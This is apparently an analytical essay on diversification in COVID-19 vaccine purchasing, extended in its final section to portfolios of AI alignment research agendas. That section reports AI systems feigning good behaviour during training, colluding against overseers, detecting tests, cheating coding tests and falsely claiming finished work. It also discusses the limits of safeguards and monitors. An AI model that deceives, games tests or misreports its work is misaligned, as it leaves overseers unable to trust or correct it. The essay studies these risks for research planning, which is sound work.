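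The approval did not mean that HHS had changed its mind. In BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back* (2026), Jeff Coller, an RNA researcher at Johns Hopkins University, recalled that Kennedy had repeated his criticism on CNN three days earlier. Access is also uncertain. Most private insurers don't have to cover a vaccine free of charge until a federal advisory committee recommends it, and that committee has been unable to issue new recommendations since a judge halted Kennedy's changes to it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) reports that a 63-year-old paid $40 for the new flu shot and that mandatory coverage could be delayed until January 2029.

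Moderna's bird flu vaccine survived because it got another funder. HealthDay's *Moderna Starts Large Bird Flu Study Despite Earlier HHS Funding Loss* (2026) reports that CEPI promised up to $54.3 million and that Moderna began a trial in April 2026, with a planned 4,000 adults in the United States and Britain. An HHS spokesman defended the cuts at the time, repeating the argument about mutating viruses and adding that the companies had already received huge subsidies. Officials still saw promise in mRNA for other uses, such as cancer.

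For the projects that depended on BARDA, this was a failure of the whole platform. In one day, it hit vaccines from different companies, against different viruses and at different stages of development. The probabilities in the 2020 models could not have captured it, because they came from trial records and experts' views of the science and manufacturing. Success in trials did not prevent it either, since the government cut the platform that had produced its two most widely used COVID-19 vaccines.

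Even here, the affected projects did not all use the same platform. On the same day, BARDA also ordered a partial halt to a trial of a COVID-19 vaccine pill, which uses an adenovirus instead of mRNA. Vaxart (2026), the company developing it, says the order cut enrolment by about half. The pill and the mRNA projects shared a funder. A developer worried about this kind of risk would gain more from a second funder than from a second technology.

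### How the label limits the model

The same six vaccines form different groups depending on the label used to sort them:

| Vaccine | Platform | Stabilised spike | Baltimore plant | US development money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | Yes | No | No |
| Moderna | mRNA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Viral vector | No | Yes | Yes |
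| Novavax | Protein subunit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein subunit | Yes | No | Yes |

A model can link vaccines only through the labels its authors choose. The CGD model labels vaccines by platform, so a factory or funding problem at one company doesn't change its estimates for vaccines on other platforms. The nested model adds subcategories, but each belongs to a single platform. Suppliers and funders don't fit that structure, because one supplier can serve both an mRNA vaccine and a protein vaccine. The modeller would have to add them as separate conditions that apply across platforms, as the published code already allows for targets.

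Planners could have added some of these labels in 2020. They knew that all six vaccines targeted the spike, and they could see from the contracts that two relied on Emergent. Government scientists were already tracking common supplies to fix shortages, but the published portfolio models did not use such a list. The political decision of 2025 was much harder to foresee. A planner in 2020 could have noted that many projects depended on one government, but would have had little basis for quantifying the risk.

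More labels also mean more probabilities to guess, and the experts interviewed for the CGD model already struggled to rate correlation within platforms. But leaving out a label is also a guess. If a modeller estimates each vaccine's overall odds correctly but omits a shared cause, the risk from that cause is counted in each candidate's own probability, which the model treats as independent. The model then usually understates the portfolio's risk. Competition for scarce supplies is an exception, because a vaccine that fails may free up bags and filters for the rest.

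## Was the breadth of the portfolio worth its cost?

OWS used the same contracts to back several vaccine candidates and to pay for factory capacity. Backing more candidates raises the chance that at least one vaccine works, while adding capacity speeds up the supply of doses once one has worked. A government can do either without the other, for example by backing six vaccines with a small plant each, or one vaccine with a huge plant. Most published estimates of the programme's benefits concern speed, and they offer little evidence on whether six candidates were better than two.

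### What extra capacity would have bought

After the first approvals, Ahuja and colleagues compared the capacity the United States had bought with the capacity their model had recommended in August 2020:

| Investment before approval | Courses a year from approved vaccines | 70% of Americans vaccinated by | Benefit compared with no early investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 1.05 billion | March 2021 | $557 billion |
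| Actual | 0.45 billion | July 2021 | $390 billion |
| None | 0.45 billion, starting three months later | October 2021 | None |

The actual case combines the US contracts with AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna and spreads the doses evenly over 2021. That gives 37.5 million courses a month from 1 January, enough for 70% of the population in about six months. The case with no early investment has the same deliveries, starting on 1 April. The recommended case also starts in January, but uses the model's purchases of capacity for the same three vaccines, about 87.5 million courses a month.

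The $390 billion is therefore the value of starting three months sooner, at about $130 billion of harm a month. The other $167 billion comes from vaccinating more than twice as fast. All three cases assume the same three successful vaccines, so neither figure includes the value of insurance against candidates failing.

The actual case includes AstraZeneca's vaccine, which Americans never received. Without its 300 million doses, the contracts would supply at most 300 million courses a year, and the same method would put the finish date in October instead of July. In practice, the government made up the shortfall by ordering more mRNA doses.

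A bigger problem is that the estimate assumes people take every dose as soon as a factory makes it. Using the recommended capacity would have required almost 6 million injections a day from New Year's Day. The US campaign peaked at about 3.4 million a day in April 2021, and soon afterwards doses outnumbered the people who wanted them. By May 2023, just under 70% of Americans had completed a first course. Extra capacity would have helped most in the first few months, when old people were still waiting for doses, and much less after that.

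The harm figure also looks high. Under the model's default settings, US harm is about $126 billion a month before the economists halve it to allow for treatments and other measures. They now count about $130 billion, so they seem to have stopped halving it. If they had halved it, the extra capacity would have been worth about $84 billion.

The assumption of a three-month delay, by contrast, makes the value of the early start look too low. Ahuja and colleagues call three months a very ambitious timeline for companies that build only after approval. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, put the usual delay at six months or more. Assuming six months doubles the value of the early start to $780 billion.

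The recommended case uses the model's portfolio at a price of $20, which has 18 candidates and costs about $73 billion. OWS spent $18 billion on its six candidates, according to *Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022). The extra $55 billion probably would have paid off, because it would have produced $167 billion in benefits, or $84 billion if those benefits are halved.

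But only about $21 billion of the $73 billion pays for the three vaccines in the comparison. The other $52 billion goes to 15 more candidates, because the government doesn't know in advance which ones will work. A government that did know could have had the same speed for about $21 billion.

Castillo and colleagues estimated the worldwide value of capacity for vaccines that had already succeeded. They assumed that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month, which is twice the loss in output, and that half the capacity started in January 2021 and half in April.

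| World capacity, courses a year | Total benefit | Added by the last billion | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion | 66 |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 34 |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 23 |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 18 |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 14 |

One study estimated that, with capacity for 3 billion vaccine courses already in place, capacity for another billion would have been worth $989 billion if it had come online in April 2021, or $576 billion in July. Even the lower figure is $576 a course, when manufacturers were charging between $6 and $40.

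The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that if advance purchases had raised the world's capacity from 2 billion vaccine courses to 3 billion, they were worth $2.4 trillion. Nobody has measured how much capacity the purchases added, and Pfizer, for one, built its capacity at its own risk.

### Later estimates of the return

In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) estimated that developing and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion worldwide. They valued the benefits at $6.43 trillion if a year of healthy life is worth what health systems typically pay to gain one, and at $64.3 trillion if its value is based on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. The savings from less lost work and medical care alone came to almost $800 billion,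 about ten times the cost.

American estimates are similarly large. *Estimating the impact of vaccination on reducing COVID-19 burden* found that vaccination had saved the United States nearly $900 billion in direct health-care costs by March 2022, though it left out public spending on the campaign. *The Truth About Operation Warp Speed*, a 2025 opinion piece in RealClearHealth, cites its author's own research, which estimated $930 billion of extra economic activity in the first year and another $371 billion from fewer deaths. Both of these estimates cover treatments as well as vaccines.

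All three compare having the vaccines with having none. They are good evidence that COVID-19 vaccines were worth buying, but by that comparison a programme that had backed only Pfizer and Moderna would have done almost as well.

### The price of insurance

Ahuja and colleagues conceded in early 2021 that diversification "has so far not been critical", because so many candidates had succeeded. They added that nobody could have predicted this and that the next pandemic might be different.

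The right way to judge insurance is by whether the price was reasonable given the odds at the time, because a buyer has to decide before knowing the outcome.

In August 2020, the four OWS contracts for vaccines other than mRNA came to about $6.3 billion. Given the stage each vaccine had reached that month, the nested model puts the chance of at least one success at 32% for the two mRNA vaccines alone and 63% for all six. Adding the other four therefore raised the chance by about 30 percentage points. That was worth $6.3 billion if a working vaccine was worth more than $21 billion to the United States, or about five days of the harm that Ahuja and colleagues estimated.

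The model's estimate of mRNA's chance of success may have been far too low. Suppose there was a 95% chance that at least one of the two mRNA vaccines would work and, if both failed, an 80% chance that at least one of the other four would. Including those four then raises the chance of getting a working vaccine by only four percentage points, which is worth the cost if a working vaccine is worth at least $157 billion, or about five weeks of the pandemic's harm. A country with no vaccine would probably have waited much longer than that for one, so the other two platforms were worth buying even under these assumptions.

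The case for going well beyond six candidates is weaker. Ahuja and colleagues calculated what countries would gain if export bans limited them to five candidates each. The United States would have had an expected net benefit of $217 billion, compared with $247 billion if it could buy from any candidate. So five candidates, with as much capacity as was optimal in the model, gave 88% of the expected net benefit of the full portfolio of 27.

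Athey and colleagues favor a larger portfolio, using a simpler version of the model in which every candidate gets enough capacity to vaccinate the United States in three months. Five candidates cost $53 billion and 15 cost $177 billion. The extra ten raise the chance of at least one success by 15 percentage points, so they are worth their cost if starting three months sooner is worth at least $825 billion. The economists estimate that it is worth about twice that.

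But their estimates of the gain are for the whole world, while the factories in the example are sized for the US population. With the $390 billion that Ahuja and colleagues calculated for the United States, 15 percentage points are worth $58 billion, less than half the extra cost of $124 billion. The ten extra candidates would be worth their cost only if the factories went on to supply other countries, or if the government bought less capacity from each.

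Athey and colleagues accept that their team may have recommended too much investment, because it may have been too pessimistic about the candidates and it ignored the damage that taxes do to the economy. Officials may also have had inside information, since five of the six OWS vaccines won authorisation somewhere. They argue that such information would have strengthened the case for buying more capacity from those six. That is an argument for speed, though, and the same information would have made additional candidates less valuable.

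### If OWS had backed only one platform

With only the two mRNA vaccines, the American rollout would have looked much the same, since they supplied about 97% of the doses. The country would have lacked Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine, which was useful for people who were hard to reach twice.

With only the two viral-vector vaccines, Americans would have waited until 27 February 2021 for the first authorisation, 11 weeks longer than they did. Both vaccines relied on the Baltimore plant, which stopped production from April to late July. When the rare clots appeared, regulators would have had no other vaccine to offer young adults. The FDA might have authorised a vaccine sooner, perhaps by accepting AstraZeneca's British results, but it could not have fixed the plant's production problems.

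If the US had relied only on the two protein candidates, it would have had no authorised vaccine in mid-2021. Novavax did not report its US trial results until that June. Even if the FDA had authorised the vaccine the same day, it would have come six months after Pfizer's, and Novavax could not yet make it consistently.

At $130 billion a month, the delay alone would have cost about $330 billion with the vector pair and almost $800 billion with the protein pair. These figures exclude the production problems, which would have added to the loss. They also assume that the United States could not have bought mRNA vaccines later. Pfizer paid for its own development, so its vaccine would probably have existed anyway, but Americans would have had to wait behind other buyers.

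OWS had little reason in August 2020 to buy only the mRNA pair, although that choice is easy to suggest now. Given the stages the vaccines had reached by then, the nested model puts the chance of at least one success at 35% for the vector pair, 32% for the mRNA pair and 19% for the protein pair. Among vaccines that reach phase 3, the CGD model's inputs favour the protein pair and rank the mRNA pair last. A planner who followed either model and could back only one platform would have picked one of the two slower ones.

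So breadth mattered more than the concession suggests. Nearly every vaccine worked, but they differed widely in how soon they arrived and how well they protected people. Backing three platforms gave the United States the best of them. Athey and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that a government with several successful vaccines can use the most effective one.

### How other rich buyers fared

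Other governments also spread their orders. The vaccination figures below are approximate shares of the whole population with a full first course.

| Buyer | Vaccines reserved by the end of 2020 | Platforms | Vaccinated by the end of June 2021 | Vaccinated by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 3 | Nearly half | Just over 60% |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 4 | Nearly half | 70% |
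| European Union | 6 | 3 | A third | 70% |
| Australia | 4, one of them cancelled | 3 | Under 10% | 75% |

The table can't show how much breadth contributed. Britain and the United States had major vaccine developers at home and signed early. Australia had few infections in 2020, so it was under less pressure to hurry, and it had no plant that could make mRNA vaccines in bulk. By the end of 2021, the figures depended more on how many people wanted a vaccine than on what governments had ordered. The buyers also chose many of the same vaccines, so their results are not independent tests of diversification.

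The UK Vaccine Taskforce, led by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reserved two vaccines on each of the three platforms that OWS used, plus an inactivated vaccine from Valneva. In December 2020, Britain's National Audit Office put the expected cost of the five contracts signed by then at £2.9 billion. Britain's main campaign used only three vaccines, from AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna. The government cancelled the Valneva order in September 2021, before the vaccine was approved.

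Britain's early rollout was fast partly because, in December 2020, it extended the gap between doses from four weeks to twelve. Like extra capacity, the longer gap let more people have a first dose sooner, and it would have done so with a narrower portfolio too.

The European Union relied heavily on AstraZeneca in early 2021. By the deadline, the company had delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it had promised, according to Athey and colleagues. The EU sued for €10 per dose for each day of delay. A judge relaxed the deadlines and capped the penalty at €10 per dose in total, far less than the delay was costing Europe.

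Pfizer increased its deliveries and filled much of the gap. Diversification therefore did help the EU by insuring it against a production failure at a company whose vaccine worked. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2022 that the EU had secured a varied portfolio, though it had started buying later than Britain and the United States. The auditors also found that the negotiators had signed most of the contracts before they fully analysed problems in production and supply.

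### Australia's four vaccines

Australia's portfolio looked almost as varied as OWS's. In September 2020, the government ordered 33.8 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine and 51 million of one from the University of Queensland. CSL, a company with a plant in Melbourne, would make nearly all of these doses. In November, the government added 40 million doses from Novavax and 10 million from Pfizer. The Pfizer order was enough for only 5 million people, about a fifth of the population.

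The Queensland vaccine was a protein subunit vaccine. The researchers held the spike in the right shape with a "molecular clamp" made from fragments of an HIV protein, which could not infect anyone. But volunteers in the first trial made antibodies against the clamp as well as the spike. Some standard HIV tests detect those antibodies, so people without HIV tested positive.

The researchers had warned volunteers that this was possible, but they had not expected enough antibodies to interfere with the tests. The vaccine had otherwise produced a good immune response, with no serious safety problems. Redesigning the clamp would have taken about a year, and using the vaccine as it was would have meant changing how the country tested for HIV. CSL and the government stopped the project on 11 December 2020.

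Ahuja and colleagues put the lost contract at $1 billion. They wrote in early 2021 that the vaccine was the only one with substantial investment that had definitely failed, and that they had expected several such failures.

The government responded by ordering 20 million more doses from AstraZeneca and 11 million more from Novavax. Novavax was late, so the campaign depended mainly on AstraZeneca's vaccine. In April 2021, because of the rare clots, Australia's vaccine advisers recommended Pfizer's vaccine instead for people under 50, and in June they raised the age to 60. By then, two of the four vaccines had had unrelated problems, a third had not arrived, and the country had ordered too little of the fourth.

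An outbreak of the Delta variant began in Sydney that month, and the city spent more than three months in lockdown. Australia had ordered more doses from Pfizer by then, but most were due later in the year. It obtained another 5.5 million doses through deals with Poland, Singapore and Britain.

Supply was only part of the problem. In 2022, the Australian National Audit Office found that the health department had planned parts of the rollout late and underestimated how hard it would be to vaccinate people in aged care and disability homes. But a larger early order from Pfizer would have helped more than adding a fifth vaccine. Australia had ordered vaccines on three platforms, but had too little supply on one of them to make up quickly for problems with the others.

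### COVAX and the Serum Institute

COVAX was a global purchasing facility run by CEPI, the World Health Organization and the vaccine alliance Gavi. It pooled orders so that members could share a varied portfolio, and it used donations to supply poorer countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about 20% of people in participating countries.

By December 2020, COVAX had agreements covering vaccines from AstraZeneca, Novavax, Johnson & Johnson, and Sanofi and GSK. But its early supply depended on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and therefore on one country. The agreement with the institute covered 200 million doses, with an option on 900 million more, of either AstraZeneca's vaccine or Novavax's, which used different platforms.

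In March 2021, as infections surged in India, the government held back vaccine exports to vaccinate its own people. The Serum Institute had supplied COVAX with 28 million doses by then, and COVAX had expected 90 million more in March and April. Exports to COVAX did not resume until late November. Switching to Novavax's vaccine would not have helped, because the Serum Institute would have made that too, under the same export restrictions. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, by which time it should have delivered two billion.

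With more money at the start, COVAX might have received vaccines sooner, but rich countries had little reason to rely on it, and most made their own deals. Ahuja and colleagues calculated that a worldwide programme that shared vaccines in proportion to population would give the United States a net benefit of $114 billion, about half of what it could get by buying from just five candidates on its own.

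Castillo and colleagues estimated in early 2021 that capacity for another billion courses a year could end vaccination campaigns in low-income countries up to ten months sooner. Athey and colleagues were less sure a year later, because coverage in those countries was levelling off well below 70% even as supplies improved. In June 2022, only 13% of people there had completed a first course. But surveys had found people in poorer countries more willing to be vaccinated than Americans were, so more people might have accepted doses if they had arrived earlier.

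## Do platforms offer a good model for alignment agendas that share assumptions?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems that may be more capable than the people supervising them. Nobody knows which methods will work on such systems, so funders and companies back several agendas, each a line of research with its own method, much as governments backed several vaccines in 2020. A few researchers have asked whether the methods would fail together, but none seems to have used the vaccine models to answer. The probabilities in this comparison's examples are made up to show how the reasoning works.

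### Four agendas

The most widely used alignment methods train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. In a variant, RLAIF, an AI system rates the answers using rules that people wrote. Both methods need accurate ratings, which are hard to get when the work is beyond the raters' ability.

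Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people supervise work they couldn't check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, on the theory that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can do, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the hope that a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's imperfect answers will outperform the supervisor.

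Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model. One of their methods, representation engineering, finds patterns of internal activity that correlate with a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.

In the fourth agenda, safety by design, researchers look for a kind of system that is safe because of how it is built. Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

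### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined how much the weaknesses of these techniques overlap. They started from defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several protections so that one can hold when others fail. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

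Dung and Mai chose seven conditions that might defeat a technique:

- Cost: the technique is so expensive, or weakens the system so much, that developers won't use it.
- Capability: AI systems become far more capable than people, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, a system starts to feign good behaviour so that developers won't change it.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against the people in charge.
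- Emergent misalignment: training on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in many other areas.
- Checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: what a system learned in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

They then judged, by argument from published research, which techniques each condition threatens:

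| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
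| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three cheapest training methods, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, have the same weaknesses, except that RLHF differs on collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. The exception is generalisation, which is a problem for both and for every other technique except Scientist AI, so they call it one of the most pressing research areas.

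Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the technical problems, but they would be expensive or produce weaker systems. Dung and Mai doubt that companies in a race would accept either drawback, but suggest that publicly funded programmes could.

These judgements are tentative, as Dung and Mai say. They picked seven techniques from a much larger field and left out safety testing and monitoring systems in use. A "yes" means only that the condition creates a real chance of failure, so two techniques with identical rows would not always fail together. The table also gives every condition equal weight, although early deception would be far more dangerous than a high price.

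The paper's table and text also disagree in places. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and representation engineering looks better than iterated amplification. That would weaken the paper's claim that iterated amplification and Scientist AI are the techniques with the fewest failure modes.

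### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

Several alignment techniques use one AI system to check another. This works poorly if both make the same mistakes, and researchers have measured how often AI systems do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

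After adjusting for other features, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. Choosing a checker from another company therefore adds little diversity, and may add less as models improve. Part of the agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because two good models that both give the right answer are then counted as making the same mistake.

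Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. This is a problem for RLAIF, in which developers train one model on another's ratings.

Software provides similar evidence. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programmers who had worked separately still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who also found substantial shared failure among 48 programs written by five AI coding agents running on 23 models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test of seven safeguards on one model, in which failures correlated in all 15 measurable pairs, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.75. The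 researchers couldn't identify the cause.

For comparison, the nested model's correlation between two similar viral-vector vaccines is 0.30. But these studies measure how today's models and safeguards fail, while an agenda is a bet on methods for systems that don't exist yet. The studies give a reason to doubt that agendas are independent, but they don't provide a figure to use in a model of agendas.

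### A grid instead of a tree

The nested model is a tree in which each vaccine belongs to a single platform. Even for vaccines, it was a poor fit for shared causes such as the spike target and the Baltimore factory.

The platform model fits alignment agendas less well than it fits vaccines. Weak-to-strong generalisation and iterated amplification both belong to the scalable oversight agenda, but in Dung and Mai's table they share only one weakness, generalisation. Weak-to-strong shares all six of its weaknesses with RLAIF, which belongs to another agenda. A planner who funded one technique from each agenda could easily choose two with the same risks.

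A grid with a row for each agenda and a column for each assumption avoids this problem. An assumption here is a claim about AI systems or their development that must be true for an agenda to work. Each of Dung and Mai's failure modes is the opposite of an assumption. For example, "systems collude" is the opposite of the assumption that they don't.

Many alignment agendas share the assumption that tests predict how a model will behave in use. Developers test a model before release and infer how it will act afterwards, perhaps over longer tasks and with more at stake. If a model can detect that it is being tested, or if real situations differ too much from the test, that inference fails for RLHF, debate and representation engineering alike.

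Another shared assumption is that a model's written reasoning reflects how it decides. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Evidence up to 2026 suggests that this reasoning is often informative but sometimes leaves out or misstates what led to the answer. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, also relies on readable reasoning in its work on Scientist AI. In the design, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. Dung and Mai's table, in which Scientist AI looks unusually independent, has no column for this assumption.

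The arithmetic is similar to that for vaccines. Suppose there are four agendas and two assumptions, and each assumption has a 70% chance of being true. Each agenda also has a part of its own, which has a 50% chance of working.

| Agenda | Needs assumption 1 | Needs assumption 2 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 35% |
| B | Yes | No | 35% |
| C | No | Yes | 35% |
| D | Yes | Yes | 24.5% |

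A funder that can afford two agendas gets these chances of at least one success:

| Pair | Calculation | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 × (1 − 0.5²) | 52.5% |
| A and C | 1 − 0.65² | 57.8% |
| A and D | 0.7 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.65) | 47.3% |

A and C are the best pair because they share no assumption. D is a poor partner for A partly because it is less likely to succeed, which accounts for about 7 points of the 10-point difference between the last two rows. The rest arises because D can never succeed when A's assumption is false.

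D doesn't fit anywhere in a tree. If a modeller put it on the branch for assumption 1, the model would treat C and D as unrelated and give a 51% chance that at least one of them succeeds, instead of the correct 47%.

The grid also helps to choose the next agenda. A, B and C together have a 69% chance of at least one success. Adding D raises this by only 3 percentage points. Instead of D, another agenda like A would add 6 points, another like C would add 8, and one that has the same 35% chance of success but depends on a third assumption would add 11.

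The probabilities are much harder to estimate for alignment agendas than for vaccines. In 2020, planners had decades of data on how many vaccine candidates pass each phase, and experts still struggled to rate the correlation within a platform. Alignment researchers have no record of agendas that succeeded or failed on systems more capable than people. Some alignment assumptions may also depend on what developers do. While vaccine developers couldn't change whether the spike protein was a good target, an AI company can choose training methods that make its models' reasoning easier or harder to read.

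### When one success isn't enough

A country with one good vaccine and enough doses doesn't need another, so the vaccine models calculate the chance of at least one success. Dung and Mai make a similar assumption about safety techniques when they describe each layer of defence as sufficient by itself.

Other researchers expect techniques to work only in combination. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), made this case in an October 2025 talk that Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Scalable oversight can provide a training signal for good answers, but the model may learn from it unreliably or find a shortcut that generalises badly. Interpretability might reveal the shortcut, but interpretability researchers also need a judgement of which behaviour is good, which oversight can supply.

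If both agendas have to work, the advice to diversify reverses, and it is better for them to share an assumption. In the example above, A and B both succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.5², or 17.5%. A and C both succeed with probability 0.35², or about 12%, because they need two assumptions to be true instead of one. So before spreading its money, a funder has to decide whether a second agenda is a backup for the first or something the first needs in order to work.

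In 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gave two reasons for pursuing several research directions at once. It hoped that systems combining them would deserve more confidence than systems using any one of them, and it wanted a hedge in case some of the problems couldn't be solved.

Some evidence suggests that combining methods helps. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered a model's training data, then added circuit-breaking, which trains the model to disrupt its own internal activity when it starts on something dangerous. The combination resisted attacks that put examples in the prompt, and it resisted attacks on the model's internal activity better than filtering alone did. The model's other abilities stayed about the same. This evidence concerns safeguards against misuse by people, and it may not carry over to a system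 that is itself trying to get around them.

Some techniques may not combine at all. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all fit how companies build models now. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in one process, and Scientist AI needs a new design. A government could give one vaccine to older people and another to younger people, but a company would have to fit its techniques into the same model.

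### Failures that look like successes

CureVac learned that its vaccine had fallen short when researchers counted the trial participants who fell ill. Alignment researchers can't run an equivalent trial, because it would mean putting a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and waiting to see what happens.

Alignment researchers have to rely on indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, experiments on smaller models and probes of internal activity. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that human judgement about what such results imply is systematically flawed. They are mainly concerned with plans to hand alignment research over to AI agents. They report that on impossible coding tasks, one recent model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and another falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. If agents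 learn to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting.

Shared assumptions are also a problem in alignment research. A safety assessment may draw on dozens of studies, each sound within its stated uncertainty. But if they all assume that tests predict behaviour in use, together they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent studies would. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this worse, because agents that share training data and internal settings will make similar errors and produce far more studies than people can compare.

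A broad portfolio is worth less when tests can pass methods that don't work. Suppose a funder backs six independent agendas, each with a 35% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 92%. But if a method that doesn't work still passes its tests 20% of the time, and the funder picks one of the methods that pass, the chance of picking one that works is only 71%. Adding more agendas can't raise that chance above 73%. With six agendas, cutting the false pass rate from 20% to 5% raises it to 86%. Once a portfolio has a few agendas, improving the tests may help more than adding agendas.

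For some problems, good tests already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on known faults such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around the rules. Benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether a fix had worked, so the result didn't depend on anyone's impression. The agents improved scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The vaccine comparison works fairly well for faults like these. It is weakest for faults nobody has described yet, or that appear only in systems capable of hiding them.

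Vaccine trials also missed the rare blood clots, but regulators could pause a vaccine once doctors noticed them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment will allow such corrections, because a single wrong decision to deploy a system could be catastrophic.

### People, money and grants

Money was the main limit on portfolios in the vaccine models, and a government could usually buy a second vaccine without making the first less likely to work. In alignment research, experienced people may be scarcer than money. Irving estimates that all alignment work so far adds up to a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches.

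In 2026, Irving and colleagues from AISI and the research group Timaeus launched Resolution, a non-profit that aims to raise $100–150 million at first and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders say a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the things limiting how quickly the field can spend the available money, and admit that their own hiring may make the shortage worse. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving explains that he wants a portfolio of bets because no single one is "all that likely to work".

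Splitting a scarce team can make each agenda less likely to succeed, an effect the vaccine models leave out. Suppose that with a full team, agenda A's own part has a 50% chance of working and A as a whole has a 35% chance. If half the team moves to agenda C, and each half has a 25% chance of making its own agenda's part work, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds falls to 32%. Splitting the team raises that chance only if each half has at least a 28% chance with its own part. A second small team may still be worthwhile, particularly if people in large teams hinder one another, but the benefit of diversifying is no longer obvious.

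Putting the teams in one organisation may reduce that drawback. Resolution's founders expect a partial success in one area to fill the gap left by a partial success in another. For example, theory about how models learn might show when in training intervention matters most, and scalable oversight might then show what to teach at those moments. If they are right, a second agenda can make the first more likely to succeed, which a second vaccine rarely did. Close contact could also spread a mistaken assumption to every team, and the founders plan to give research directors a lot of autonomy to preserve variety.

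Public funders have spread their money widely. AISI's Alignment Project awarded its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million fund. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

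AISI judged more than 800 applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team strength (UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). None of these criteria concerns overlap with other projects. Like Operation Warp Speed, the fund seems to have pursued variety by category, in this case academic fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. It also sought areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated, although many of its suggested questions were about scalable oversight and debate, where its own team had worked most.

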